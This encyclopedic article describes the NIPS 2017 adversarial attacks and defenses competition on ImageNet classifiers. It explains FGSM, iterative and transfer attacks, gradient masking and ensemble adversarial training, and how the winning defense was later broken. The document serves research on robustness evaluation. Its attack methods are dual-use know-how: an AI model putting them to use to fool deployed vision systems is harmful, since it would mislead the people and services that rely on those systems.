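# The NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses Competition

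## What the competition set out to test

The NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses Competition pitted programs that alter photographs to fool image classifiers against classifiers built to withstand them. An image classifier is a program, here a neural network, that gives a photograph one label, such as "washer" or "airplane", from a fixed list. Small, deliberate changes to the photograph, often too slight for a person to notice, can make the network give a wrong label. Google Brain, then Google's deep learning research group, ran the contest from July to October 2017 for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now abbreviated NeurIPS.

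A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, competing as TSAIL, won the defense track with a classifier that correctly labelled 95.3% of the attacked images, averaged over all the attacks. By February 2018, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of the same published method to 0%, as they reported in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They changed no colour value by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, while the smallest limit in the competition had been 4. Their attack succeeded because they had full knowledge of how the defense worked, more than the competition's attackers had. Much of the field's vocabulary describes such differences in what attackers know.

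### Why the organizers wanted a contest

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google Brain organized the competition. Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, hosted the website and leaderboard and collected the submissions, which the organizers then ran themselves. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017) lists it among five contests the conference chose from 23 proposals. The competition offered no prize money, only the chance to present at the conference.

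Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in their report on the event, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, that the competition was motivated by the difficulty of measuring how well attacks and defenses work. In ordinary machine learning, researchers measure a finished model's error rate on data they have set aside. This works because the test data resemble the data the model will later receive. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the inputs. Researchers who propose a defense must therefore decide which attacks to test it against, and a good result may mean either that the defense is strong or that the attacks were weak. Similarly, a high success rate for an attack may only mean that the researcher implemented the opposing defense badly.

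In a contest, the attacks are chosen by independent teams who want the defense to fail, rather than by the defender. Kurakin and colleagues called this a "useful intermediate form of evaluation". They considered it closer to real security conditions than a defender's own tests, and less conclusive than a mathematical proof, which would be ideal but is hard to obtain for deep networks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defense fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A defense that survives every attack in a contest may still fail against an attack that nobody submitted.

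### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. An attack on an image classifier $f$ changes an image $x$, whose true label is $y$, into an altered image $x'$. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, so that $f(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $f(x') = t$, where $t$ is a wrong label chosen in advance.

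The difference between targeted and non-targeted attacks matters on ImageNet, the large photograph collection whose label set the competition used, because many of its classes are similar. A non-targeted attack can succeed by making the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. A targeted attack that has to make it label the dog an airplane is much harder. Non-targeted attacks are harder to defend against, though, because the defender has to rule out every wrong label instead of just one.

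The competition also defined how slight a change to an image had to be. A digital photograph stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. An attack could change each number by at most a set amount, the perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon). Mathematicians call this an L∞ bound, because the L∞ norm of a list of changes is the size of the largest one. The bound doesn't limit the number of changes, so an attack could alter every pixel in the image.

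The competition used limits from 4 to 16, or about 1.6% to 6% of the full range. A viewer could probably tell apart two flat grey patches that differed by 16 levels if they were side by side, but the same change is much less conspicuous when scattered over a photograph as fine speckle. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε to 16 or less in most of their experiments because people perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all.

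### How gradient attacks work

Most attacks start from the loss $J(x, y)$, which measures how badly the network does on image $x$ when the right label is $y$. For these classifiers the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label, so it is close to 0 when the network is confident and correct, and grows as that probability shrinks. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker keeps those weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, using the gradient $\nabla_x J$ to decide how. The gradient has one slope for each colour value in the image, which is positive if increasing that value would raise the loss and negative if decreasing it would.

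Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true}))$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope and discards its size. Every colour value with a nonzero slope moves by exactly ε, up or down. Here is the step on four grey pixels with ε = 4 and invented slopes:

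| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 200 | 30 |
| Slope of the loss, per level | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Value after FGSM | 124 | 60 | 204 | 26 |

Pixel C changes as much as pixel B, even though it barely affects the loss. The limit applies to each value separately, so leaving C alone would not allow larger changes to other pixels. If the slopes stay constant over the step, the loss rises by 4 × (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.03) = 0.44. Random changes of the same size would on average leave the loss unchanged, because about half of them would lower it.

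Changing four pixels has a small effect, but a photograph has many more. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because networks behave in a roughly linear way, so these small effects add up. With $n$ values and an average slope of size $m$, the total change in the loss is about $\varepsilon m n$. An image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values. Even if the average slope were only 0.00001 per level, ε = 4 would raise the loss by 10.8, enough to lower the probability of the right label from near certainty to about 1 in 50,000.

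FGSM relies on the slopes staying constant over the whole step, and in a deep network they often do not. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the obvious remedy in 2016, a series of smaller steps with a fresh gradient each time. This is iterative FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_N + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_N, y_{true}))\}$$

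Here α is the size of one step. The Clip operation keeps each value within ε of the original image and between 0 and 255. The 2016 experiments used α = 1, with 5 steps for ε = 4 and 20 steps for ε = 16. In the example above, suppose the slope at pixel C turns negative once C reaches 202. Four steps of size 1 would take C to 201, 202, 201 and 202, close to where the loss peaks, while FGSM would have overshot to 204. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true label with the chosen wrong one and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for the chosen label.

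On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM cut the accuracy of Inception v3, a standard network, by about half even at the smallest values of ε, but did little further damage until ε passed 32. The iterative method's extra steps let it do more damage with finer changes over the range of ε relevant here.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as the term is used in this field, is iterative FGSM from a random starting point within the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it 100,000 times on each of several small test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became a standard test of defenses. The name covers a much wider family of methods in optimization, and in the TSAIL team's paper, *Defense against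 Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017), PGD stands for "pixel guided denoiser".

### Access to the model, and transfer

All these formulas need the gradient of some network, which an attacker can compute directly only with access to that network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of any defense. Black-box attackers lack this knowledge, but some can still query the model by submitting their own images and observing its outputs. With enough queries, they can train a copy of the hidden model or search for an adversarial example by trial and error.

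The competition used the most restrictive setting for attackers, a black-box attack without queries. Each attack program received clean images and had to return altered ones without testing them on any opposing classifier. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the proposal for a follow-up contest, described the 2017 event as pitting models against attacks "only indirectly". The new contest would allow attackers a limited number of queries.

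An attack under these conditions depends on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. The attacker runs a gradient attack on a surrogate model, often a public network trained on similar photographs, and hopes that the result also fools the target model. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of examples that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. Attacking several surrogates at once helps, since an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool the target. The technique still works. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public surrogates to mislead commercial systems that answer questions about images, and described visual robustness as "still largely unsolved".

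### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The most popular defense at the time was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical, because FGSM is cheap enough to produce new examples throughout training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

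$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is a search for the change δ within the limit that makes the loss $L$ largest, and the outer part is a search for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, an attack algorithm has to approximate the inner search. If that algorithm is weak, the network may learn to resist little besides that attack.

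Gradient masking can make a defense look robust by making gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A designer can cause it deliberately, for instance by replacing smooth operations in the network with hard thresholds, so that nearly every gradient becomes zero. Adversarial training can also cause it by accident. White-box gradient attacks then fail, although the boundaries between classes have hardly moved. An attacker can often still succeed by using the gradients of a surrogate model to create adversarial examples that transfer to the defended model. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat it as a warning sign when black-box attacks beat white-box attacks on the same defense.

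The competition was a demanding test for defenses that only mask their gradients. Attackers never used the defenders' gradients, so masking them gave little benefit.

### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

It was also less demanding in terms of what an attacker knows about the defense. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, separated attackers by this knowledge. An oblivious, or "zero-knowledge", attacker does not know that a defense is present and makes examples on the undefended model. An adaptive attacker designs the attack after the defense is fully specified and targets the classifier and its defense together.

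One defense that Carlini and Wagner tested was a digit classifier retrained with an additional "adversarial" class so that it could flag altered images. It caught 98.5% of the examples they made on the unprotected network. When they ran the same attack on the protected network, the attack succeeded every time, with an average change to the image only about 10% larger.

That paper appeared in May 2017, the month Google Brain announced the competition, but adaptive testing was not yet normal practice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that almost no new defenses were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Even then the tests were often too weak, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, most of which had already been tested adaptively. The term "white-box" could also mislead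 in 2017. Liao and colleagues reported strong results for their denoiser against white-box attacks, but acknowledged in a footnote that these were oblivious attacks in Carlini and Wagner's sense, meaning that the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not account for the denoiser in front of it.

The competition's attackers knew they would face defenses, and the best of them practised on published, adversarially trained classifiers, but they could not target a particular rival's design. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) considered security against oblivious attackers, who are unaware of the defense, to be of no practical use, since any serious attacker would expect a defense and try to get around it. In their view, even a black-box attacker may know which defense is in use and lack only its exact parameters,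 but the competition withheld both from its attackers.

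## How entries were run, scored and ranked

The competition had three tracks: non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. Every entry was a program. Attack programs received photographs and returned altered copies. In the targeted track, each photograph came with a wrong label that the attack had to make classifiers assign to it. Defense programs were classifiers that labeled the altered copies. A team could enter more than one track, and TSAIL won all three.

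### The photographs and the timetable

The organizers, Kurakin and colleagues, chose ImageNet classification because it was hard enough to be interesting and familiar enough for teams to reuse existing classifiers. ImageNet's photographs had been public for years, and teams might have tuned their programs to them, so the organizers collected photographs that fit ImageNet's labels but had never appeared in a public dataset. They labeled these with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave teams 1,000 of the photographs at the start as a development set and kept another 5,000 secret for the final round.

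This way of labelling probably favoured photographs that are easy to classify. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) won both attack tracks at CAAD 2018, a follow-up contest with nearly the same rules. In *CAAD 2018*, they measured error rates on the 1,000 development photographs without any attack. The standard network Inception v3 mislabelled 3.1% of them, and TSAIL's winning defense mislabelled 1.7%. If the secret photographs were equally easy, defenses that did badly in the final round lost most of their points to the attacks rather than to difficult photographs. TSAIL's defense mislabelled 4.7% of the images in that round, so perhaps a third of its errors would have occurred without an attack.

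The competition opened on July 4, 2017, according to NeurIPS. Three development rounds followed, with deadlines on August 1, September 1 and September 15, and then a final round with a deadline on October 1. In every round the organizers gathered the entries submitted so far, ran them against each other and scored them. The development rounds were optional, used the development photographs and had no effect on the final ranking.

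These rounds let a team see how its current program performed against the other entries and adjust it before the next round. Teams could also learn about rivals' programs. Preferred Networks, the Japanese company whose team iwiwi came fourth in the non-targeted attack track, recalls that other participants noticed its program's unusually short run time before the competition ended. The organizers supplied simple sample programs as baselines, and the best entries in each track improved on them from round to round.

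### One round, step by step

In the final round, the organizers took these steps:

1. They split the 5,000 secret photographs into 50 batches of 100.
2. They drew a perturbation limit for each batch at random from four values: 4, 8, 12 and 16.
3. They ran every attack on every batch. Each attack program received the photographs and the limit, and targeted attacks also received the target labels.
4. They compared each returned image with the original and clipped back any colour value that had moved by more than the limit.
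5. They ran every defense on every batch of altered images from every attack.
6. They identified the programs that had failed to process some of their images, excluded them as opponents, and computed the scores.

Each batch had a single limit, so all attacks worked under the same limit on any given photograph. A program that exceeded the limit gained nothing, because the clipping removed the excess. Teams had to prepare for more limits than the organizers used. According to Sharma and colleagues, the limit could be any whole number from 4 to 16, and team iwiwi built its attack to handle all 13 values. But the procedure that Kurakin and colleagues published uses only the four values in step 2.

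All the attacks finished before the first defense started. Each attack produced one altered copy of each photograph, and every defense received the same copy. Each program ran in a Docker container, a sealed software environment that protected the organizers' machines from malicious code and cut the program off from the outside world. The rules required teams to release their entries as open source, as Sharma and colleagues note, but the full set became available only after the competition.

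Non-targeted attacks did not receive the true labels of the photographs. Sangxia Huang, who took second place in both attack tracks, used a public classifier to predict each label and then attacked the predicted label. The photographs were easy to classify, so the predictions were probably nearly always right.

A defense received 100 images at once, all altered by the same attack under the same limit, so it could look for signs of that attack across the batch, an advantage it would rarely have outside a competition. *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, by the participant toshi-k, describes one such defense, which used statistics of the batch to choose between two ways of averaging predictions and placed 23rd. The 2018 follow-up contest, whose rules are set out in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, prevented such methods by requiring each classifier to handle one image at a time and keep no memory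 of earlier ones.

### Time limits and computing costs

Each program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images, including the time to start up and load its networks. If it took longer, the system stopped it and moved on to the next batch. According to Sharma and colleagues, the machines had 24 GB of memory and an NVIDIA Tesla K80 graphics processor.

The time limit mattered most to attackers. An iterative attack has to compute a new gradient on every surrogate model at every step, so adding a model means taking fewer steps. toshi-k, who came fifth in the non-targeted track, attacked three models and chose 15 steps to finish in time, but wrote that more steps or more models would easily have made the attack stronger. Four of the top five non-targeted attacks needed between 421 and 497 seconds for a typical batch. Team iwiwi's needed only 76, because the team had trained a network in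 advance to produce the altered images directly. The attack tracks therefore ranked programs partly by how well they used five seconds per photograph, whereas a real attacker altering a single image could spend hours on it.

Most of the computation went into running the defenses. With 156 attacks and 50 batches, there were up to 7,800 batches of altered images, and each of the 107 defenses had to process all of them, for a total of about 835,000 runs. The organizers used 100 virtual machines in Google's cloud, each running one program on one batch at a time. The work would have taken about five days if every defense had needed 51 seconds per batch, the winner's median, and 48 days if every defense had used its full 500 seconds.

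Excluding queries kept the computation manageable, because each attack had to alter each photograph only once, however many defenses there were. The 2018 competition allowed up to 1,000 queries per image. Its organizers calculated in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that a full tournament with 100 attacks, 100 models and only 200 images would require 2 billion queries, taking up to 925 days on one graphics processor. They held elimination rounds instead, which cut the maximum to 82 days.

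### How the points added up

An attack earned one point each time it fooled a defense on an image, and a defense earned one point for each image it labelled correctly. Programs that crashed or ran out of time earned nothing for the images they had not processed. The organizers divided each total by the number of points available, so scores ranged from 0 to 1.

The organizers did not want crashes to affect opponents' scores. When scoring attacks, they left out any defense that failed to label even one image, and when scoring defenses, they left out incomplete attacks. Attackers therefore gained nothing from images that made a defense crash. The 2018 contest was harder on defenders because any valid image that caused an error in a model counted as a successful adversarial example.

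In symbols, let $I_k$ be the $k$-th of $N$ photographs, $y_k$ its true label and $t_k$ the target label. $D$ is the set of defenses used for scoring, $A$ is the set of attacks used for scoring, and $|D|$ and $|A|$ are their sizes. The scores build on the accuracy $R(d,a)$ of one defense $d$ against one attack $a$, which is the share of the attack's images that the defense labels correctly:

$$R(d,a) = \frac{\text{number of photographs with } d(a(I_k)) = y_k}{N}$$

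The average score of a non-targeted attack $a$ is the share of its images, over all defenses, that received a wrong label:

$$1 - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} R(d,a)$$

For a targeted attack, only the target label counts. If $H(d,a)$ is the share of the attack's images to which defense $d$ gives the target label $t_k$, the average score is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} H(d,a)$$

The average score of a defense $d$ is its accuracy over the images from all attacks:

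$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} R(d,a)$$

When a non-targeted attack is run against a defense, exactly one of them scores a point on each image. With a targeted attack, both can fail to score. For example, if a photograph shows a washer, the target label is "airplane" and the defense labels it "oven", the attack has missed its target and the defense is wrong, so neither gets a point.

The set $A$ contained both targeted and non-targeted attacks. Of the 156 attacks submitted, 65 (about 42%) were targeted, and Kurakin and colleagues describe these as much weaker. They were weak at producing the target label but could still cause other errors, as in the washer example. Including them probably still raised the defenses' averages.

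Each score also combined results from all four perturbation limits. For example, a hypothetical defense might correctly label 98% of images at ε = 4, 96% at 8, 90% at 12 and 76% at 16. If each limit applied to the same number of batches, its score would be 90%, which would not show how quickly its accuracy fell as the limit rose.

After the competition, the organizers also computed worst-case scores, which had no effect on the ranking. For a defense, this is its accuracy against whichever single attack did it the most damage:

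$$\min_{a \in A} R(d,a)$$

For a non-targeted attack, it is the success rate against the defense that resisted it best:

$$\min_{d \in D}\,\bigl(1 - R(d,a)\bigr)$$

The figure was useless for targeted attacks because it was 0 for all of them. Each faced at least one defense that never output the target label.

### The final field and the results

The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* lists 153 participants for non-targeted attacks, 107 for targeted attacks and 187 for defenses, presumably with some overlap. According to toshi-k, the final leaderboard dates from November 14, six weeks after the deadline.

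Not all of these entries seem to have counted as opponents. Kurakin and colleagues give each leading entry's raw number of points as well as its score, and dividing one by the other gives the number of points available. For TSAIL's defense:

$$\frac{691{,}044}{0.953164} \approx 725{,}000 = 145 \times 5{,}000$$

The same calculation for TSAIL's non-targeted attack gives:

$$\frac{410{,}363}{0.781644} \approx 525{,}000 = 105 \times 5{,}000$$

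The organizers therefore appear to have scored the defenses against 145 attacks and the attacks against 105 defenses, though they state neither total. The other 11 submitted attacks and 2 submitted defenses had probably failed to process some of their images. However, the team behind the second-placed defense says its defense faced 156 attacks, which is the number submitted.

The defense results below include the top five defenses, the defense with the highest worst-case score, and the best baseline. Times are medians for a batch of 100 images.

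| Rank | Defense | Average score | Worst-case score | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 |
| 56 | Best baseline (a published, adversarially trained network) | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 |

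Among the non-targeted attacks, less than three percentage points separated first place from fifth:

| Rank | Non-targeted attack | Average score | Worst-case score | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% | 423 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% | 421 |
| 3 | Stanford & Suns | 77.4% | 27.2% | 497 |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% | 76 |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% | 448 |
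| 44 | Best baseline (FGSM) | 34.6% | 1.7% | 17 |

The best targeted attack succeeded about half as often as the best non-targeted one:

| Rank | Targeted attack | Average score | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 40.2% | 392 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 36.9% | 414 |
| 3 | FatFingers | 36.8% | 493 |
| 4 | Anil Thomas | 36.5% | 495 |
| 5 | WNP | 34.8% | 487 |
| 24 | Best baseline (iterative, 20 steps) | 20.0% | 127 |

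The best attack fooled defenses 78% of the time, and the best defense was right 95% of the time. Both figures could be this high because they are averages over opponents, many of which were weak. FGSM, the one-step attack that the organizers supplied as a sample, would have placed 44th among the 91 non-targeted attacks, so about half of them did no better. About half of the defenses also did no better than the best baseline, a publicly available network. Strong attacks therefore gained most of their points, and strong defenses many of theirs, against weak opponents.

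The attacks also resembled one another. Sharma and colleagues observe that most participants used iterative gradient attacks on several surrogate models at once, and the surrogates were often the same public networks. A defense that disrupted this one kind of attack could therefore do well against many of the 145 attacks.

### Average and worst-case scores

With 145 attacks counted equally, each contributed at most 1/145, or 0.69 percentage points, to a defense's average score. Suppose that a defense labels 97% of images correctly against 144 of the attacks and only 10% against the last one. Its average score is

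$$\frac{144 \times 97\% + 1 \times 10\%}{145} = 96.4\%$$

If the defense had resisted the last attack as well as the others, it would have scored 97%. Failing almost completely against that attack lowers its score by 0.6 points, and it would still have won the competition.

The winner's actual record was similar. TSAIL's defense averaged 95.3%, but against one attack its accuracy was 11.8%, or 592 of the 5,000 images. Its average over the other 144 attacks was only slightly higher, at 95.9%. That one attack accounted for 13% of the defense's errors in the final round.

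The defense lost 33,956 points in total, so at most seven attacks could have caused 4,408 errors each. A defense could still rank well despite such failures. TSAIL finished 3.0 percentage points ahead of iyswim, more than a defense would lose by dropping from 100% to 0% accuracy against four attacks.

Rafael Moraes's defense placed 24th, with an average score 8.1 points below the winner's, but it classified at least 53.6% of the images correctly against every attack, the highest worst-case score in the track. Ranking the top five by worst-case score would have put erko's defense first and TSAIL's fourth. Teams had no incentive to improve their worst-case scores, because only the average determined their rank. A defense that gained one point against every ordinary attack by failing completely against one unusual attack would have moved up the table.

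Which score is more informative depends on what the attacker can find out. The average score is the chance that a defense correctly labels a randomly chosen image altered by a randomly chosen attack. It is a fair estimate of how the defense would do against an attacker who cannot test anything and has no reason to prefer one attack over another. The worst-case score applies to an attacker who knows, or happens to pick, the attack that works best. Kurakin and colleagues similarly concluded that a defense can achieve high average accuracy but remain vulnerable if an adversary manages to find the images that fool it.

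The most damaging attack on TSAIL's defense fooled it on 88% of the images, within the competition's perturbation limits. The attack used no queries to the defense and no knowledge of it. The competition's results therefore already contained evidence that the winning defense could fail badly.

Averaging also affected the attack ranking, although the gaps were smaller. TSAIL's non-targeted attack beat Sangxia's by 0.48 points, about half of what a single defense contributed to the score. But Sangxia's attack had the highest worst-case score in the track. It fooled the defense it did worst against on 34.1% of the images, compared with 13.6% for TSAIL's. An attacker who wanted some success against any defense, without knowing which to expect, would have done better with Sangxia's second-place attack.

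The worst-case score can overstate how well a defense holds up, because it measures the defense against one attack program used on every photograph. If one attack fools a defense on only the first half of the photographs and another on only the second half, the worst-case score is 50%, but an attacker who used the right program for each photograph would succeed every time. So 53.6% is only an upper limit on how well Moraes's defense would have held up against the best combination of the submitted attacks.

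*Adversarial Vision Challenge* describes the scoring of the 2018 contest, which was closer to this stricter standard. For each image, the organizers took the smallest change with which any of the five best attacks fooled the model. The model's score was the median of these sizes over all images. A single attack that fooled the model with small changes on most images therefore gave it a low score, even if the model resisted the other four.

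One participant in the 2017 competition tried to correct for weak opponents with an alternative ranking modelled on PageRank. PageRank, Google's method for ordering web pages, gives a link more weight if it comes from a page that itself ranks highly. A similar ranking of attacks would give more credit for fooling a strong defense than a weak one. Team iwiwi's attack came first in this ranking, which Preferred Networks took as a sign that it was especially effective against the top defenses. Neither the company nor Kurakin and colleagues, who also mention the result, give the formula, so the ranking is weak evidence on its own. The attack was not effective against every defense, since its worst-case score of 13.5% was the lowest among the top five.

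## The baseline defense: ensemble adversarial training

The organizers' strongest sample defense was an Inception-ResNet-v2, a standard image classifier. Researchers from Stanford, Google Brain and Pennsylvania State University, including competition organizers Kurakin and Goodfellow, had trained it to resist transferred attacks. It led the first development round, but in the final it scored only as well as the defense in 56th place.

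Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues developed the method in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) after finding a flaw in how researchers then applied adversarial training to ImageNet.

### How one-step training can fail

To keep the cost of adversarial training down on ImageNet, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained an Inception v3 on a one-step attack instead of an iterative one. It was a variant of FGSM that moves the image toward the label the network considers least likely, $y_{LL}$:

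$$x^{adv} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL}))$$

The resulting network resisted one-step attacks but not iterative ones. Adversarial examples made by iterative attacks rarely transferred between networks, so the network's developers expected it to withstand black-box attacks too, but Tramèr and colleagues found that it did not.

The problem is that the attack takes its gradient from the same network that is in training. Each update to the weights changes both the classifier and the attack on it, and there are two ways to lower the loss on the attack's output. In the intended outcome, no image within the perturbation limit has a high loss:

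$$J(x^{adv}, y_{true}) \approx \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x', y_{true}) \approx 0$$

In the other, high-loss images still exist, but a single step no longer finds them:

$$J(x^{adv}, y_{true}) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x', y_{true})$$

The training procedure measures only the left-hand side, so it cannot distinguish the two outcomes. The second is a case of gradient masking. Here is how it might look for one colour value that starts at 120, with ε = 4 and invented losses:

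| Colour value | 116 | 118 | 119 | 120 | 121 | 122 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

At 120 the loss falls as the value rises, so FGSM lowers the value to 116, where the loss is even smaller than at the start. Raising the value to 124 would have done the damage. A small wrinkle in the loss around the original image is enough to send FGSM in the wrong direction.

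Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. On 1,000 images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a strong iterative attack reached against an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% against the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average, at 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, but they had become poor indicators of where the loss was high.

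The attack had also become weaker. An unprotected Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the one-step examples made on an ordinary Inception v3, but 31.1% of those made on the adversarially trained version. If training had only made the network resistant to a strong attack, examples made on it should have remained just as harmful to other networks.

An attacker can get past such a wrinkle by first moving slightly in a random direction. In the table above, a random move to 122 reaches a point where the loss slopes upward, and the next step leads to 124. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack that takes a random step of half the perturbation limit, then a gradient step for the remaining half. At ε = 16 it raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random one raised it to only 58.3%, so a first step along the gradient at the original image was worse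 than a random one. On the ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps did better than the random start, as one would expect.

Transferred examples, which are made without access to the network, exposed the same weakness. One-step examples from Inception v4 produced an error rate of 36.3%, about ten points higher than the white-box version of the attack.

### Training on examples from other models

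Ensemble adversarial training generates many of its adversarial examples on other networks, whose weights stay fixed. Updates to the network being trained cannot weaken these examples, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly. Because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, they are still a reasonable approximation of a strong attack on the network being trained.

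The competition's baseline used an ordinary Inception v3 and an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 as its fixed networks. For each small batch of training images, the procedure picked one of three networks at random (the two fixed ones and the one in training) and replaced half of the batch with one-step adversarial examples made on that network. About a third of the adversarial examples therefore came from the gradients of the network in training. Training ran on 50 machines for 175 passes through the data, slightly more than the roughly 160 an ordinary network of this type needs.

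To measure resistance to transfer, Tramèr and colleagues made examples on three networks that had played no part in the training. They used five attack methods, both one-step and iterative, on each network and on all three combined, for 20 attacks in total. The table gives error rates at ε = 16:

| Network and training | No attack | White-box, one step | Most damaging of the 20 transferred attacks |
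|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, own examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, two fixed networks (the baseline) | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

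Transferred attacks raised the baseline's error rate by only 6.8 points over its rate on unaltered images, and the training reduced its accuracy on unaltered images by just 0.6 points. Adding a third fixed network to Inception v3's training barely improved its resistance to transferred attacks, but made white-box one-step attacks much more effective because fewer of the training examples came from Inception v3 itself. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit came from generating adversarial examples independently of the network being trained, and little from the variety of the examples.

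The method did not protect against stronger white-box attacks. Attacks that used a random start or several steps succeeded about as often as they did against the Inception v3 trained only on its own adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues considered this acceptable for defending against black-box attackers, as long as the stronger attacks transferred poorly.

They also proved that if a network resists the attacks from the fixed networks used in training, its average error on a new black-box attack is bounded, provided the new attack is not much stronger on average than those in training. The size of the bound depends on how different the attacks are. Attackers in the competition had an incentive to look for stronger attacks, and they soon had access to the network itself.

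### From first place to 56th

In the first development round, with a deadline of August 1, 2017, the baseline correctly labelled 95.3% of the attacked images and came first among 70 defenses. The runner-up scored 89.9%. The baseline correctly labelled 97.9% of the same photographs without any attack, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points on average.

Tramèr and colleagues then published the weights in a file dated August 18. In the final round the baseline scored 77.3%, and against the most damaging attack it classified 93 of the 5,000 photographs correctly, or 1.9%. Its average error rate had risen almost fivefold, from 4.7% to 22.7%. If its accuracy had stayed at 95.3% against most attacks and fallen to 1.9% against the rest, about 28 of the 145 attacks would have been enough to produce the final score. The damage was probably spread over more attacks with less extreme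 results.

Anyone with the weights could use the network as a surrogate, and leading attackers did. Kurakin and colleagues report that TSAIL's non-targeted attack used it as one of eight surrogates. Sangxia's non-targeted attack used it as one of seven. These transfer attacks were effectively white-box attacks against the baseline.

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who competed as erko, measured how much this access mattered by running an iterative attack at ε = 16 on different groups of surrogates and recording how often the baseline network erred. Examples made on seven ordinary networks fooled it 24% of the time. When the surrogates included the baseline itself, the error rate was 94% or 95%, depending on which other networks the attack used. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 160 images, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

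Publishing the network also gave attackers a reason to concentrate on it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, more than half of the final defenses built on it, so an image that fooled the baseline could also fool many of them.

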